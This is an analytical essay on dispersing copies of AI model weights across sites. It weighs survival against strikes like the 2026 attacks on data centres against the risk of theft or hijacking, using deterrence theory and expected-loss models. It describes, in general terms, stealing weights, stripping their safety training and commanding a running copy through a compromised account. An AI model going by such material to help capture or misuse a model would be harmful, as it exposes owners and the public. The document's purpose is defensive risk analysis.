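# Dispersing AI Copies: Survival Against Capture

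## What is being dispersed, and what can an adversary do to it?

Dispersal means keeping copies of an AI system at several sites so that no single attack removes them all. Companies already do this to serve users from nearby, to have backups in case of fire or equipment failure, and because some countries require them to process certain data locally. War is now another reason. In 2026 drones struck data centres in the Gulf and in Russia, so anyone who depends on an AI system has cause to ask what would survive an attack.

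Every additional site is also a place where an outsider can steal the system or take command of it. The owner, meaning a state, company or institution that holds the system lawfully, can lose the system altogether or lose exclusive control of it. A measure that guards against losing the system altogether may make losing exclusive control more likely.

### What a site holds

The core of a trained model is its weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. A *copy* is a complete set of these weights at one site, and the *host* is the organisation and the machines that hold it. Weights do nothing by themselves. To get an answer or an action out of them, a host needs four other things:

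- serving software, which loads the weights, passes requests to the model and returns its output, and which must match the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections);
- hardware, usually racks of specialised AI chips with power, cooling and a network connection;
- keys, the cryptographic secrets that decrypt stored weights and prove that an order comes from the owner;
- authority to act, meaning the accounts and permissions through which the model's output has effects elsewhere, such as the right to make a payment or operate a switch.

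A *running copy* is loaded on such hardware and can answer, decide or act. A stored copy is a file on a disk. A *sealed copy* is a stored copy that the owner has encrypted, with the key kept somewhere else, and it cannot run until someone supplies the key. A running copy is useful within seconds, but its weights normally lie in readable form in the memory of networked machines, and an intruder may be able to give it instructions. An intruder cannot command a sealed copy, and anyone who steals it without the key gets an unreadable file. However, a sealed copy takes longer to put to use, and the owner has to bring the key and hardware together, possibly at a very bad time.

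Model weights are much cheaper to copy than to produce. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation of how to protect model weights, puts the storage that frontier models need in the terabytes. A two-terabyte file, for example, crosses a link of ten gigabits per second in about 27 minutes, and the original is unchanged afterwards. By contrast, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. RAND also sees the size of the file as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a few pages of code. An owner with permission to copy the weights doesn't have to evade these defences as a thief does.

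Nobody can duplicate the hardware in this way. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report of October 2026 carried by KSL, describes how Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs its supercomputers on Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. Mikhail Klimarev, an IT expert, told Reuters that replacing such chips could take a long time, because Western sanctions force Russian buyers to import through indirect routes at high cost. Sanctions make Russia an extreme case, but a second running copy anywhere requires a second set of chips, a building and a power supply. An owner can therefore keep many stored copies but rather few running ones. A count of copies can overstate how ready the system is, since an owner with ten stored copies and one surviving cluster of chips may be able to run only one copy.

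### Destruction, theft and hijacking

*Destruction* is an attack after which nobody can use the copy. The simplest form is a strike on the building. Kahn (2026) reported that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon Web Services data centres in early March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, causing outages that affected banking and payments. Amazon said that only the two Emirati sites were "directly struck", and that a drone that landed nearby damaged the one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026).

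An attack can halt a data centre without destroying the machines inside. In October, Ukrainian drones hit the Yandex sites that hosted all three of the company's operating supercomputers, and for some time Yandex would not say whether the machines had survived. According to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), the company later said that they were undamaged and that it was deploying them at new locations. Yandex had an obvious incentive to reassure its customers, but if its statement is accurate, it lost the use of the sites and kept the supercomputers, which are the scarce part of the system.

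An adversary can also destroy copies without explosives, for example with software that wipes disks. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on security for AI laboratories, warns in *Security* (2025) of sabotage directed at a model's training data or its integrity, including covert sabotage whose effect builds up gradually. A copy too corrupted to work counts as destroyed, but if the adversary has altered it to follow their orders, it has been hijacked.

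*Theft* means that an adversary obtains the weights. The owner's copy may remain intact, and the owner may not notice. RAND counts one certain theft of a leading model and perhaps a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. These were leaks from companies, not military operations, but they show the important point that nobody could take the weights back once outsiders had them.

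Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND lists two requirements, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and adds that the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. It estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Thiergart considers two consequences much worse than the lost investment: whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, and the owner no longer controls who uses the model or for what. Experience with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately, supports her on both. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The same applies to a stolen model, except that the thief has it rather than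 the public.

*Hijacking* means that an adversary gains command of a running copy, with or without obtaining its weights. Suppose an electricity company lets a running copy open and close circuit breakers on instructions from a control-room account. An intruder who obtains the password to that account can order the copy to cut off a city's power without taking any files, and the model would still be working as its designers intended.

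Theft and hijacking, which together can be called *capture*, give the adversary different things. A hijacker gets the permissions and connections the owner gave that copy, but only until the owner cuts off its account or power. A thief keeps the weights permanently but gets none of the permissions. This difference also limits how much an owner can learn from research on weight security. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It explicitly excludes the model's integrity, its availability and the misuse of legitimate interfaces, so a host could meet RAND's highest standard against theft and still be easy to bomb.

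### Every copy, or any one

To disarm the owner by destruction, an adversary must reach every copy. To steal the system, it needs to succeed at only one.

If five hosts hold identical weights, an attack that wrecks four of them still leaves the owner with a working system. Because weights are easy to copy, the owner can replace the lost copies from the fifth as soon as hardware is available. But a theft from any one host gives the adversary everything that all five contain. RAND makes a related point about published models, where securing particular copies no longer has any value. After a theft by a single adversary, the owner still has reason to keep the weights from everyone else, but security at the other four hosts no longer keeps them secret from that adversary.

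Ukraine's strikes on Yandex give some evidence about destruction. They hit three of the company's six data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Two stopped operating, the third lost several modules, and outages spread to other companies' websites. About a month later, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), the company said it could not recover the other 2.84% because equipment was critically damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex also said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. It has since switched backup on by default for new virtual machines and opened an additional site without disclosing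 its location.

Yandex had an interest in blaming its customers for the loss, and the figures cover customer data, not model weights. Still, only data with a second copy survived the loss of a building, and the same would apply to weights. We can't use the percentages to estimate how well dispersal would protect a particular model from someone determined to erase it. The strikes appear to have been aimed at Russia's capacity to develop AI, whereas an adversary seeking a specific set of weights would also go after the backups.

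As with theft, an adversary needs to hijack only one copy, but the gain depends on how much authority the owner has given that copy. An adversary gains far more from a copy that can move money or launch an operation on its own than from one that can only answer questions.

Although an adversary must destroy every copy but steal only one, theft is not necessarily more likely, because it may be harder. A data centre has an address that a drone can reach, as Kahn observes, while a thief has to extract terabytes from a guarded network. Five easy strikes may be more likely to succeed than one difficult theft, especially if the copies share a location or a flaw. Whether another copy helps depends on how likely theft and destruction are and how much the owner would lose from each.

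### Why survival matters for deterrence

A commercial owner wants its system to survive so that service can resume. A state might also want the system's known ability to survive to deter attacks. This reasoning comes from nuclear strategy, particularly from Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst whose best-known essay appeared in January 1959. According to The Defense Post (2024), he wrote it to counter the widespread belief that war would not happen as long as both superpowers had atomic weapons.

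An attacker who moves first can destroy weapons on the ground, so the size of an arsenal in peacetime is a poor measure of its power to deter. In the RAND version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A force that can do this is called a *second-strike force*. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter put the chance of one bomber surviving at about one in a million, even if the ten were kept at separate points in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater. The protection that ten sites give depends on how many attacks the other side can make, and Rovere's attacker had a thousand missiles for every bomber.

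Wohlstetter considered some dispersal essential but doubted that it would be enough alone, partly because of its cost. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting equipment might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could eliminate it about sixteen million. After allowing for unreliable and inaccurate missiles, he estimated that the cost ratio still favoured the attacker by roughly ten to one or better. His objection applies almost unchanged to running copies of a large AI model, because each additional copy needs a data centre, which is expensive, hard to conceal and exposed to cheap drones. It applies less to stored copies, since another one costs little more than a disk and a guarded room, and the attacker has to find it first.

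Survival is also only one of the six hurdles that he said a retaliatory force must clear. The table pairs each hurdle with its counterpart for a hypothetical AI system that a state keeps to act after an attack, for instance by running cyber operations against the attacker.

| Wohlstetter's hurdle | Counterpart for a hypothetical AI system |
|---|---|
| Operate stably in peacetime, within budget and without accidents | Hosts remain funded and guarded for years; no copy acts on a false alarm |
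| Survive the attack | At least one copy remains, with hardware to run it |
| Make and communicate the decision to retaliate | Someone with authority, or a rule set beforehand, releases the system, and the order and keys arrive |
| Reach enemy territory | The copy has power and a network path to its target |
| Penetrate active defences | The operation gets past monitoring and blocking |
| Destroy the target despite passive defences | The damage outlasts the target's backups and manual workarounds |

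The AI system in the right-hand column is hypothetical, but the strikes, the leaks and the chip shortage are real. The facilities in the 2026 reports were commercial. Amazon's supported banks and payment firms, and Yandex said its supercomputers serve its own products and train language models. Such reports could not show whether some government privately maintains a retaliatory system.

Dispersal helps at the second hurdle and can make the first and third harder. Wohlstetter warned that systems that depend on extremely decentralised control raise the risk of accidents, and that an enemy may jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send orders. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* concluded that the control system must itself survive the attack, and that widely dispersed weapons need positive signals, meaning explicit orders before they act, to avoid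 accidental war. Ten surviving copies that nobody can lawfully activate would deter no one. The owner could avoid this problem by letting each copy decide for itself, but that would place the authority to retaliate at every host, where a hijacker would look for it.

Theft weakens deterrence less visibly. An adversary that captures a missile gains only that missile, but one that steals an AI's weights can run as many copies as its hardware allows and study their behaviour in private. It could then practise against the system and prepare defences for the fifth and sixth hurdles while the owner still believes every copy is safe.

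## When does one more copy raise the total risk?

An owner can weigh the benefit of another copy against its danger by estimating how likely and how harmful each outcome is, then adding up the expected losses.

### The expected loss from n copies

Suppose the owner keeps one copy at each of n equally well-defended sites. Let d be the chance that an adversary destroys a given copy within a set period, such as a year, and let c be the chance that an adversary captures it in that period. If the copies' fates are independent, the chance that all n copies are destroyed is dⁿ. The chance that every copy escapes capture is (1 − c)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one capture is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

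If losing every copy costs the owner D, and one or more captures cost it C, the expected loss is

D·dⁿ + C·(1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

*Robust secret storage in networks* (Zlatić, 2026) derives the same two probabilities for a secret that every node of a network stores in full. It weights the two risks by how often node failures and hacking attacks occur, but not by how bad the results would be. In the formula above, d and c already include how often attacks occur, so D and C only express how bad the results would be.

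The table uses d = 0.3 and c = 0.02, which are illustrative values rather than estimates for any real site. Its last three columns give the expected loss as a multiple of D, for an owner who considers a capture as bad as losing the system, five times as bad, or twenty times as bad.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one capture | Loss if C = D | Loss if C = 5D | Loss if C = 20D |
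|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.0% | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 9% | 4.0% | 0.130 | 0.288 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 0.086 | 0.321 | 1.203 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 7.8% | 0.086 | 0.396 | 1.561 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 9.6% | 0.099 | 0.483 | 1.924 |

When the two losses are equal, four copies are best, but the unrounded total is only slightly lower than for three (0.0857 compared with 0.0858). Most of the benefit comes from the second copy. If capture is five times as bad as losing the system, two copies are best. If it is twenty times as bad, a single copy is best, even though that leaves a 30 per cent chance of losing the system.

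### A test for the next copy

An owner that already has n copies can find out whether to add another by subtracting the expected loss with n copies from the expected loss with n + 1. The new copy lowers the total only if

D·dⁿ·(1 − d) > C·c·(1 − c)ⁿ

The left side is the benefit. A new copy saves the system only if an adversary destroys all n existing copies but not the new one, which happens with probability dⁿ·(1 − d). The right side is the harm. The new copy adds harm only if it is captured and none of the existing copies are, because taking the same weights again from another site does the owner no further harm in this model.

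With the illustrative values and C = D, a fourth copy brings a benefit of 0.0189 and a harm of 0.0188, while a fifth brings a benefit of 0.0057 and a harm of 0.0184. Each added copy cuts the next one's benefit by 70 per cent but its harm by only 2 per cent. As long as d and c add up to less than one, the benefit shrinks faster than the harm, so once a copy fails the test, every later copy at a similar site will fail it too.

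The owner needs only a rough estimate of C. With the same d and c, a second copy is worth adding if capture is less than 10.7 times as bad as losing the system, a third if it is less than 3.3 times as bad, and a fourth if the two are about equally bad. For example, an owner that estimates capture to be between four and ten times as bad as loss should keep two copies.

If C is more than 35 times D, even the first copy fails the test, and by this arithmetic the owner should delete the weights and accept the loss of the system. *Beyond Just Data Privacy* (Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina, 2007) describes a computer system that deletes all the data it receives, which makes it perfectly private but of very little use. For an AI system whose theft would be catastrophic, deletion could still be a serious option.

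The test also works when sites differ in their chances of destruction and capture, as real sites do. Suppose the owner has three copies at sites like those in the example and is considering a fourth site, with C = D and the same 30 per cent chance of destruction. If the chance of capture there is 0.2 per cent, the harm is 0.0019, about a tenth of the benefit, and the owner should clearly add the copy. If the chance of capture is 10 per cent, the harm is 0.094, five times the benefit. The owner can also add the price of the copy to the right side, measured in the same units as D and C. The price will hardly matter for a stored file, but it could change the decision for a running copy that needs its own building full of chips.

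### When more sites share one budget

The example assumed that the owner could protect a fifth site just as well as the first without taking resources from the other four. But guards, security engineers and money are limited, so a new site may leave every existing site less secure.

Suppose the owner has 49 units to spend on preventing capture and divides them equally among the sites. Let the chance of capture at a site be 1 / (1 + b), where b is the number of units spent there. A single site gets all 49 units and has the same 2 per cent chance of capture as before. Two sites get 24.5 units each, and the chance at each rises to 3.9 per cent. With three sites, the chance at each is 5.8 per cent.

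| Copies | Chance of capture at each site | Chance of at least one capture | Loss if C = D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.320 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.167 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 16.3% | 0.190 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 26.9% | 0.277 |

The best number of copies falls from four to two when all the sites share a single budget. The overall chance of capture rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies if each site has its own budget, but almost with the square of that number if they share one, because each new site adds a target and weakens the others. The example keeps the chance of destruction, d, at 30 per cent throughout, but d would rise as well if the same 49 units also had to pay for air defence or thicker walls.

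This result assumes that the thief puts one unit of effort into every site, however many there are. That is plausible if the effort goes into a tool that works anywhere, such as a program that exploits a flaw in common server software. It is less plausible if the thief has to recruit an insider at each site, because recruiters are limited too. If the thief has only one unit in total and divides it equally among the sites, attack and defence at each site decrease at the same rate. The chance of capture at each site then stays at 2 per cent, and the best number of copies is four again.

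### What research on defence budgets found

Gregory Levitin, a reliability engineer at the Israel Electric Corporation, and Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger have written a series of papers on whether a defender should add more elements or protect them better. In *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (2008), they considered a defender who divides a fixed resource between adding elements and protecting them. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over all the elements or over a subset it chooses. They measured damage as the demand the system can no longer meet.

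In these papers, a *contest success function* gives the chance that an attack on an element succeeds. If the attacker spends T on the element and the defender spends t, the chance is

Tᵐ / (Tᵐ + tᵐ)

The exponent m, called the contest intensity, sets how much the difference in spending matters. At m = 0, every attack has an even chance of succeeding, whatever the two sides spend. At very high values of m, the side that spends more nearly always wins. The 49-unit example uses the formula with m and T both equal to 1.

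Levitin and Hausken's models cover destruction but not theft. Even so, there can be too many copies, because each one uses money that could have protected the others. To see this with their contest function, suppose the attacker and the defender have one unit each, each element costs 0.1 units, and m is 1. The defender spends the rest on protection and needs only one element to survive. The chance of losing everything is 53 per cent with one element and falls to 13.2 per cent with five. It is slightly higher with six and reaches 23 per cent with eight. With ten, the defender has nothing left for protection, so the attacker is certain to destroy them all. If each element costs 0.2 units, the best number drops from five to three.

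Levitin and Hausken (2009), in *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, studied a defender who divides a budget between genuine elements and decoys. They found that the best number of genuine elements falls steadily as elements become more expensive or more vulnerable. They also found that contest intensity matters too much to ignore, but an AI owner has no obvious way to measure it.

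Xiao and Peng (2018), in *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems*, combined all three kinds of spending and allowed the attacker to recognise some of the decoys. In their numerical example, the system needs four working elements. A genuine element costs 0.1 units and a decoy costs 0.03. Giving the attacker more resources lowered the best number of genuine elements and raised the best number of decoys. Giving the defender more generally did the reverse. So a badly outspent defender does better to mislead the attacker than to build more targets that it cannot protect.

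These models omit a further advantage of decoys for an AI owner. A decoy site with no weights can draw an attack away from a real copy, which lowers the chance of destruction at the real sites, and it doesn't add to the chance of theft because a thief who breaks in gets nothing. This only works if the decoy is convincing, so an empty data centre would have to draw power and exchange traffic like a full one.

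Thin protection is particularly dangerous when an attacker can choose where to concentrate. Wang, Ren and colleagues give an example in *Improving System Reliability against Rational Attacks under Given Resources*. Each side has 18 units, and whoever assigns more to a component wins it. If the defender puts two units on each of nine components that decide by majority vote, an attacker can put three on each of six, win them all and control the vote. The defender does much better by relying on only three components, with four units each, and putting the other six units into decoys. The same attack then fails against all three, and the system gives the right answer 97 per cent of the time. However, if the attacker targets only four, with 4.5 units each, reliability drops to 66 per cent.

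This literature supports the direction of the 49-unit result, in that an owner with a fixed budget should usually stop adding sites earlier than one who can fully protect every new site. It doesn't establish how many sites an AI owner should have. The papers model generic systems with budgets in abstract units, and their measure of damage omits the risk specific to AI copies, that one successful attack gives the adversary everything.

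### When one survivor is not enough

One surviving file is enough to preserve the weights, but an owner that has to serve customers or run operations straight after an attack may need two or more working sites, each with its own hardware.

Suppose it needs at least two. The system now fails if no copy survives or if only one does, and the chance of that is

dⁿ + n·dⁿ⁻¹·(1 − d)

With four copies and d = 0.3, the chance of losing all four is 0.8 per cent, and the chance that exactly one survives is 7.6 per cent. The chance of failure is therefore 8.4 per cent, about ten times as high as when one survivor suffices.

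The owner can respond by adding copies, but each one is another opportunity for capture. If C = D and every site has the original 2 per cent chance of capture, the best number of copies rises from four to six, and the lowest expected loss rises from 0.086 to 0.125. Five copies are almost as good, at 0.127. If the sites have to share the 49 units, the best number is four and the expected loss is 0.353. Needing a second survivor favours more copies, while sharing one security budget favours fewer, so an owner with both problems still faces a large risk at the best number.

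Levitin and Hausken (2009), in *Meeting a demand vs. enhancing protections in homogeneous parallel systems*, distinguish planned losses, which occur when the defender builds too few elements to meet demand even without an attack, from forced losses, which occur when an attack takes the system below that demand. An owner short of AI chips could easily face planned losses if it concentrated its protection on one site that couldn't handle the normal workload.

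An owner can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which functions must continue. A bank might need two clusters for its ordinary business but only one to process urgent payments. If one is enough for a few weeks, the bank can plan for just one cluster surviving and keep fewer copies running.

### Unknown probabilities

Zlatić assumes that the owner can infer the chances of failure and hacking from past statistics. This is reasonable for disks, which fail in large numbers under similar conditions. But there have been few attacks on sites that hold AI weights, and there is no obvious way to count the times an attack could have happened but didn't. Ukraine's drone strikes on three of Yandex's six data centres don't justify setting d at 0.5, because they were one campaign by one adversary and a hit did not always shut the site down. The known leaks of model weights are no better for estimating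 c, since owners may not have noticed other thefts.

The table shows how much the best number of copies depends on the inputs when C = D, using illustrative values that cover a wide range. Each site keeps its own level of protection, and one surviving copy is enough.

| Chance of destruction per copy | Best number if c = 0.002 | Best number if c = 0.02 | Best number if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
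| d = 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| d = 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| d = 0.6 | 11 | 7 | 3 |

At d = 0.3, a tenfold error in the chance of capture changes the best number of copies by only one or two. An error in the chance of destruction can matter more. If c = 0.02, an owner that believes d is 0.1 will keep two copies, but if d is really 0.6, it should keep seven. How much a mistake adds to the expected loss also depends on how bad capture would be. In the original example, if C = D, keeping five copies when four would be best adds 0.013. If C = 20D, keeping two copies when one would be best adds 0.182.

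The formula also treats d as fixed, although an adversary's success at one site can affect its chances at the next. Levitin and Hausken's *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts* examines a system that needs only one surviving element and faces both accidents and attacks. If the accident comes first, the attacker knows which elements are left and puts all its effort into those. The last copies are then harder to protect than the first, so dⁿ understates the owner's risk. It also understates the risk when several sites share a weakness.

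Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025), in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, conclude that reliability measures designed for passive failures are insufficient against intelligent adversaries, and that validating the models they review empirically remains a challenge. An owner can reasonably use the formula to rule out poor choices, such as a fifth copy at a badly guarded site, but its inputs aren't reliable enough to decide between three copies and four.

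### Losses that do not add

Adding D and C assumes that neither loss affects the other. An adversary that steals the weights and then destroys all the owner's copies becomes the only one able to run the system, which may be worse for the owner than the sum of the two losses. The combined loss may also be smaller than the sum. If the owner kept the system to deter attacks, a theft may already have let the adversary prepare against it, so destroying the system afterwards takes away less.

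If destruction and capture are independent, they rarely happen together. With the illustrative values, the chance that all the copies are lost and an adversary captures at least one is 0.16 per cent with three copies and 0.06 per cent with four. But an adversary planning a strike has good reason to steal the weights first, so the two may happen together much more often than these figures suggest.

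C is also a single loss, however many copies the adversary captures. This assumption fits theft by one adversary better than it fits hijacking, because an intruder who commands two running copies, one controlling a power grid and the other a payment system, can do more harm than one who commands either alone. If each captured copy instead adds a loss of C, the best number of copies in the original example with C = D falls from four to three.

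Some researchers avoid adding the losses together. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina limit the chance of a break-in and then look for the arrangement least likely to lose the data. *Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) also treats survival and security as separate objectives. With the illustrative values, an owner that will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of capture can keep two copies, with a 9 per cent chance of losing both. If it will accept 10 per cent, it can keep five copies, with a 0.24 per cent chance of losing them all. The owner no longer has to say how many times worse one loss is than the other, but it still has to defend its choice of limit.

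### The period matters

Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina define their probabilities over a fixed period, such as ten years. Its length can change the best number of copies, because the risks of theft and destruction may grow at different rates. Thieves can try every day for years, whereas a missile strike may happen once, at the start of a war.

Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of capture in one year, and the owner expects a single attack during the period, with a 30 per cent chance of destroying each copy. If C = D, the best number of copies for a one-year period is four. Over three years, the chance of capture at each site rises to 5.9 per cent and the best number is three. Over ten years, it rises to 18 per cent and the best number is two. The total risk over ten years is 0.483 with one copy, 0.422 with two and 0.482 with three.

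If a similar attack comes every year and the owner restores all its copies after each one, the risk of destruction also accumulates, and the best number for ten years is four again. An owner that expects one war in a decade should therefore compare the chance of destruction in that war with the chance of theft over the whole decade, not over a single year. It could also keep few copies in peacetime and add more when an attack seems likely, so the extra sites are exposed to thieves for months instead of years. It would need to prepare those sites beforehand and notice the danger in time to move the weights.

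## What if the copies share a weakness or a location?

The formulas so far treat the copies' fates as independent, but real sites often share a power grid, a software supplier, an administrator's password or a hostile neighbour. A *shared weakness* is a flaw, key, supplier or location common to several copies, so that one event can affect them all. It makes the loss of every copy much more likely. It also makes it less likely that an adversary captures any copy at all, but an adversary who does capture one may get them all.

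### How dependence changes the arithmetic

Take the illustrative example again, with four copies, a 30 per cent chance of destruction for each and a 2 per cent chance of capture. Suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a single event, such as a regional war, that removes every site at once. If the event doesn't happen, each site still has a separate 22.2 per cent chance of destruction, which keeps the total for any one site at 30 per cent. The chance of losing all four copies is then

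0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁴ = 0.102

The chance of losing all four copies is 10.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if the sites were independent. A fifth copy would lower it only to 10.05 per cent, and no number of copies could bring it below 10 per cent.

Suppose half of the 2 per cent chance of capture comes from one flaw that lets attackers into every site. The chance at each site stays the same, but the chance of at least one capture among four copies falls from 7.8 to 4.9 per cent, because captures tend to happen together and more years pass with none. If the whole 2 per cent came from the shared flaw, the chance of losing at least one of four copies would be 2 per cent, the same as for a single copy.

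| Copies | All destroyed, independent sites | All destroyed, with a shared event | Any captured, independent sites | Any captured, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% | 9.6% | 5.9% |

If C = D, including both the shared event and the shared flaw lowers the best number of copies from four to three and raises the lowest expected loss from 0.086 to 0.150. After the third copy, more copies barely raise the chance of survival, but each new site still adds a chance of capture.

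The shared flaw lowers the chance that an adversary captures at least one copy, but it raises the chance of capturing all four from about one in six million, with independent sites, to 1 per cent. Capturing all four makes little difference to theft, since one set of weights is as good as four. For hijacking, the effect depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. The average number of captured copies is 0.08 in both cases, so if each hijacked copy does the same harm, the shared flaw leaves the expected loss unchanged. But if losing command of the last copy is especially harmful, because the owner then has nothing trustworthy to switch to, the shared flaw increases the expected loss.

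Losses can also be correlated when no single event would remove every copy. Suppose the owner doesn't know whether the next war will be limited, with a 10 per cent chance of destruction at each site, or general, with a 50 per cent chance. If the two are equally likely, each site still has a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of losing all four copies is 3.1 per cent, nearly four times what it would be if the losses were independent.

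### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services in March 2026, testing a system that Amazon had designed to survive the loss of a site. Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three *availability zones*. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, the zones in a region are isolated but lie within 100 kilometres of each other and are connected by very fast links. Each zone has its own power, cooling and networking, so a region should keep working if one zone fails. The sites have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these measures aren't designed to stop missiles.

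Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes on 1 March knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and that one zone in Bahrain lost power. The sites suffered structural damage, and fire suppression systems caused water damage in some places. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military workloads. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. If it is true, every other customer at that site was at risk because of a tenant it had not chosen.

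In April, a second zone failed in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region, where damage across several zones exceeded what its redundancy could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In the UAE, it could not restore data held only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two and on infrastructure that the whole region shared.

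The announcement concerns customers' data and resources and doesn't mention AI weights, but weights kept only in Bahrain would have been just as unrecoverable. An owner with a copy in each of the three Bahrain zones could have lost all three, while an owner with one copy in Bahrain and one in Europe would have kept the one in Europe.

Damage in the UAE was less complete. The March strikes took two zones offline, but by September Amazon had given up on the data in only one of them. In Bahrain, the attack came in stages. Amazon advised customers in March to move to other regions, weeks before the second Bahrain zone failed. It later said that most customers in both regions had moved before the losses became permanent, some by restoring backups and others by managing without the inaccessible data. A simultaneous attack on every zone would have left no time for this. We can't tell from one campaign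 how likely such an attack is, but the Bahrain case shows that separate power, cooling and networking don't make sites independent in a war.

An AI owner has less reason than a bank to keep its sites close together. Short distances help when sites must constantly exchange data, as in a payment system that has to agree on every balance. A model's weights change only when the owner updates them, so a stored copy can be on another continent if local data rules allow it.

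### Why distance does not separate software

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini use the Internet's thirteen root servers to show how the same set of sites can be strong against one attack and weak against another. These servers sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The designers meant any one of them to be able to keep the service going.

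Fires and floods at thirteen distant sites are close to independent, and wrecking all the buildings would take an attacker nearly thirteen times the effort of wrecking one. But an attacker who has taken over other people's computers can use them to overwhelm all thirteen servers with little more effort than overwhelming one. Breaking into all the servers takes thirteen times the work of breaking into one if each has its own well-chosen password, but almost no extra work if they all use software with the same back door.

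An intruder might also subvert the whole set by corrupting a single server. Littlewood and Strigini compare this to a *series system*, which fails if any one part fails. For survival, copies of an AI system form a parallel system, which needs only one working part. But they always form a series system for keeping the weights secret, because a leak from any one copy exposes them.

An identical backup may add little protection, as the maiden flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket showed in 1996. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts how the guidance software generated a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to its twin, which did the same a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. Shared maintenance can also make separate components fail together. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, several engines failed because the same maintenance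 staff had refitted the oil lines on all three without the necessary seals. Similarly, if one team sets up the servers at every AI site, it could repeat the same mistake at each.

Downer also points out that redundancy has to be managed. Aircraft have systems that detect a failed engine and signal how the pilot or the computer should respond, and duplicating those systems would require yet another to choose between them. When a British Midland jet crashed near Kegworth in 1989, investigators thought one engine had caught fire and a miswired warning system had led the pilot to shut down the other. An owner of several AI copies needs a similar system to distribute updates and decide which copy is in charge. An intruder who controlled that system could send altered weights to every site, however far apart they were.

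Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures that have a common outside cause. The two need different remedies. Moving a site out of missile range protects it from an outside cause, but to prevent a break-in from spreading through a shared administrator account, the owner must give each site separate accounts and limit what one site can do to another.

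### What diversity protects and what it exposes

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make redundant parts less likely to fail together:

- *separation*, which isolates the parts from common causes of failure, for example by giving them different buildings and power supplies;
- *forced diversity*, which makes the parts themselves different, for example by using different software for the same job;
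- *tailored diversity*, which chooses the differences so that each part is strong where another is known to be weak.

An owner could keep one copy in a bunker that drones can't penetrate and another in an ordinary building beyond the enemy's range. If the enemy has limited resources, distance can make the copies safer than they would be if each site's loss were independent of the others, because missiles fired at one site can't be used on another. If the enemy can reach only three of the four sites in one attack, that attack can't destroy every copy, even if each site has a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed.

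Running different software at different sites increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose four sites run the same serving software, and an adversary has a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw that opens all of them. If the owner switches two sites to different software, with the same but independent chance of a flaw, the thief has two chances to succeed instead of one. However, an intruder who wants to control every copy now needs to find both flaws. These figures are illustrative and ignore all other ways of breaking in.

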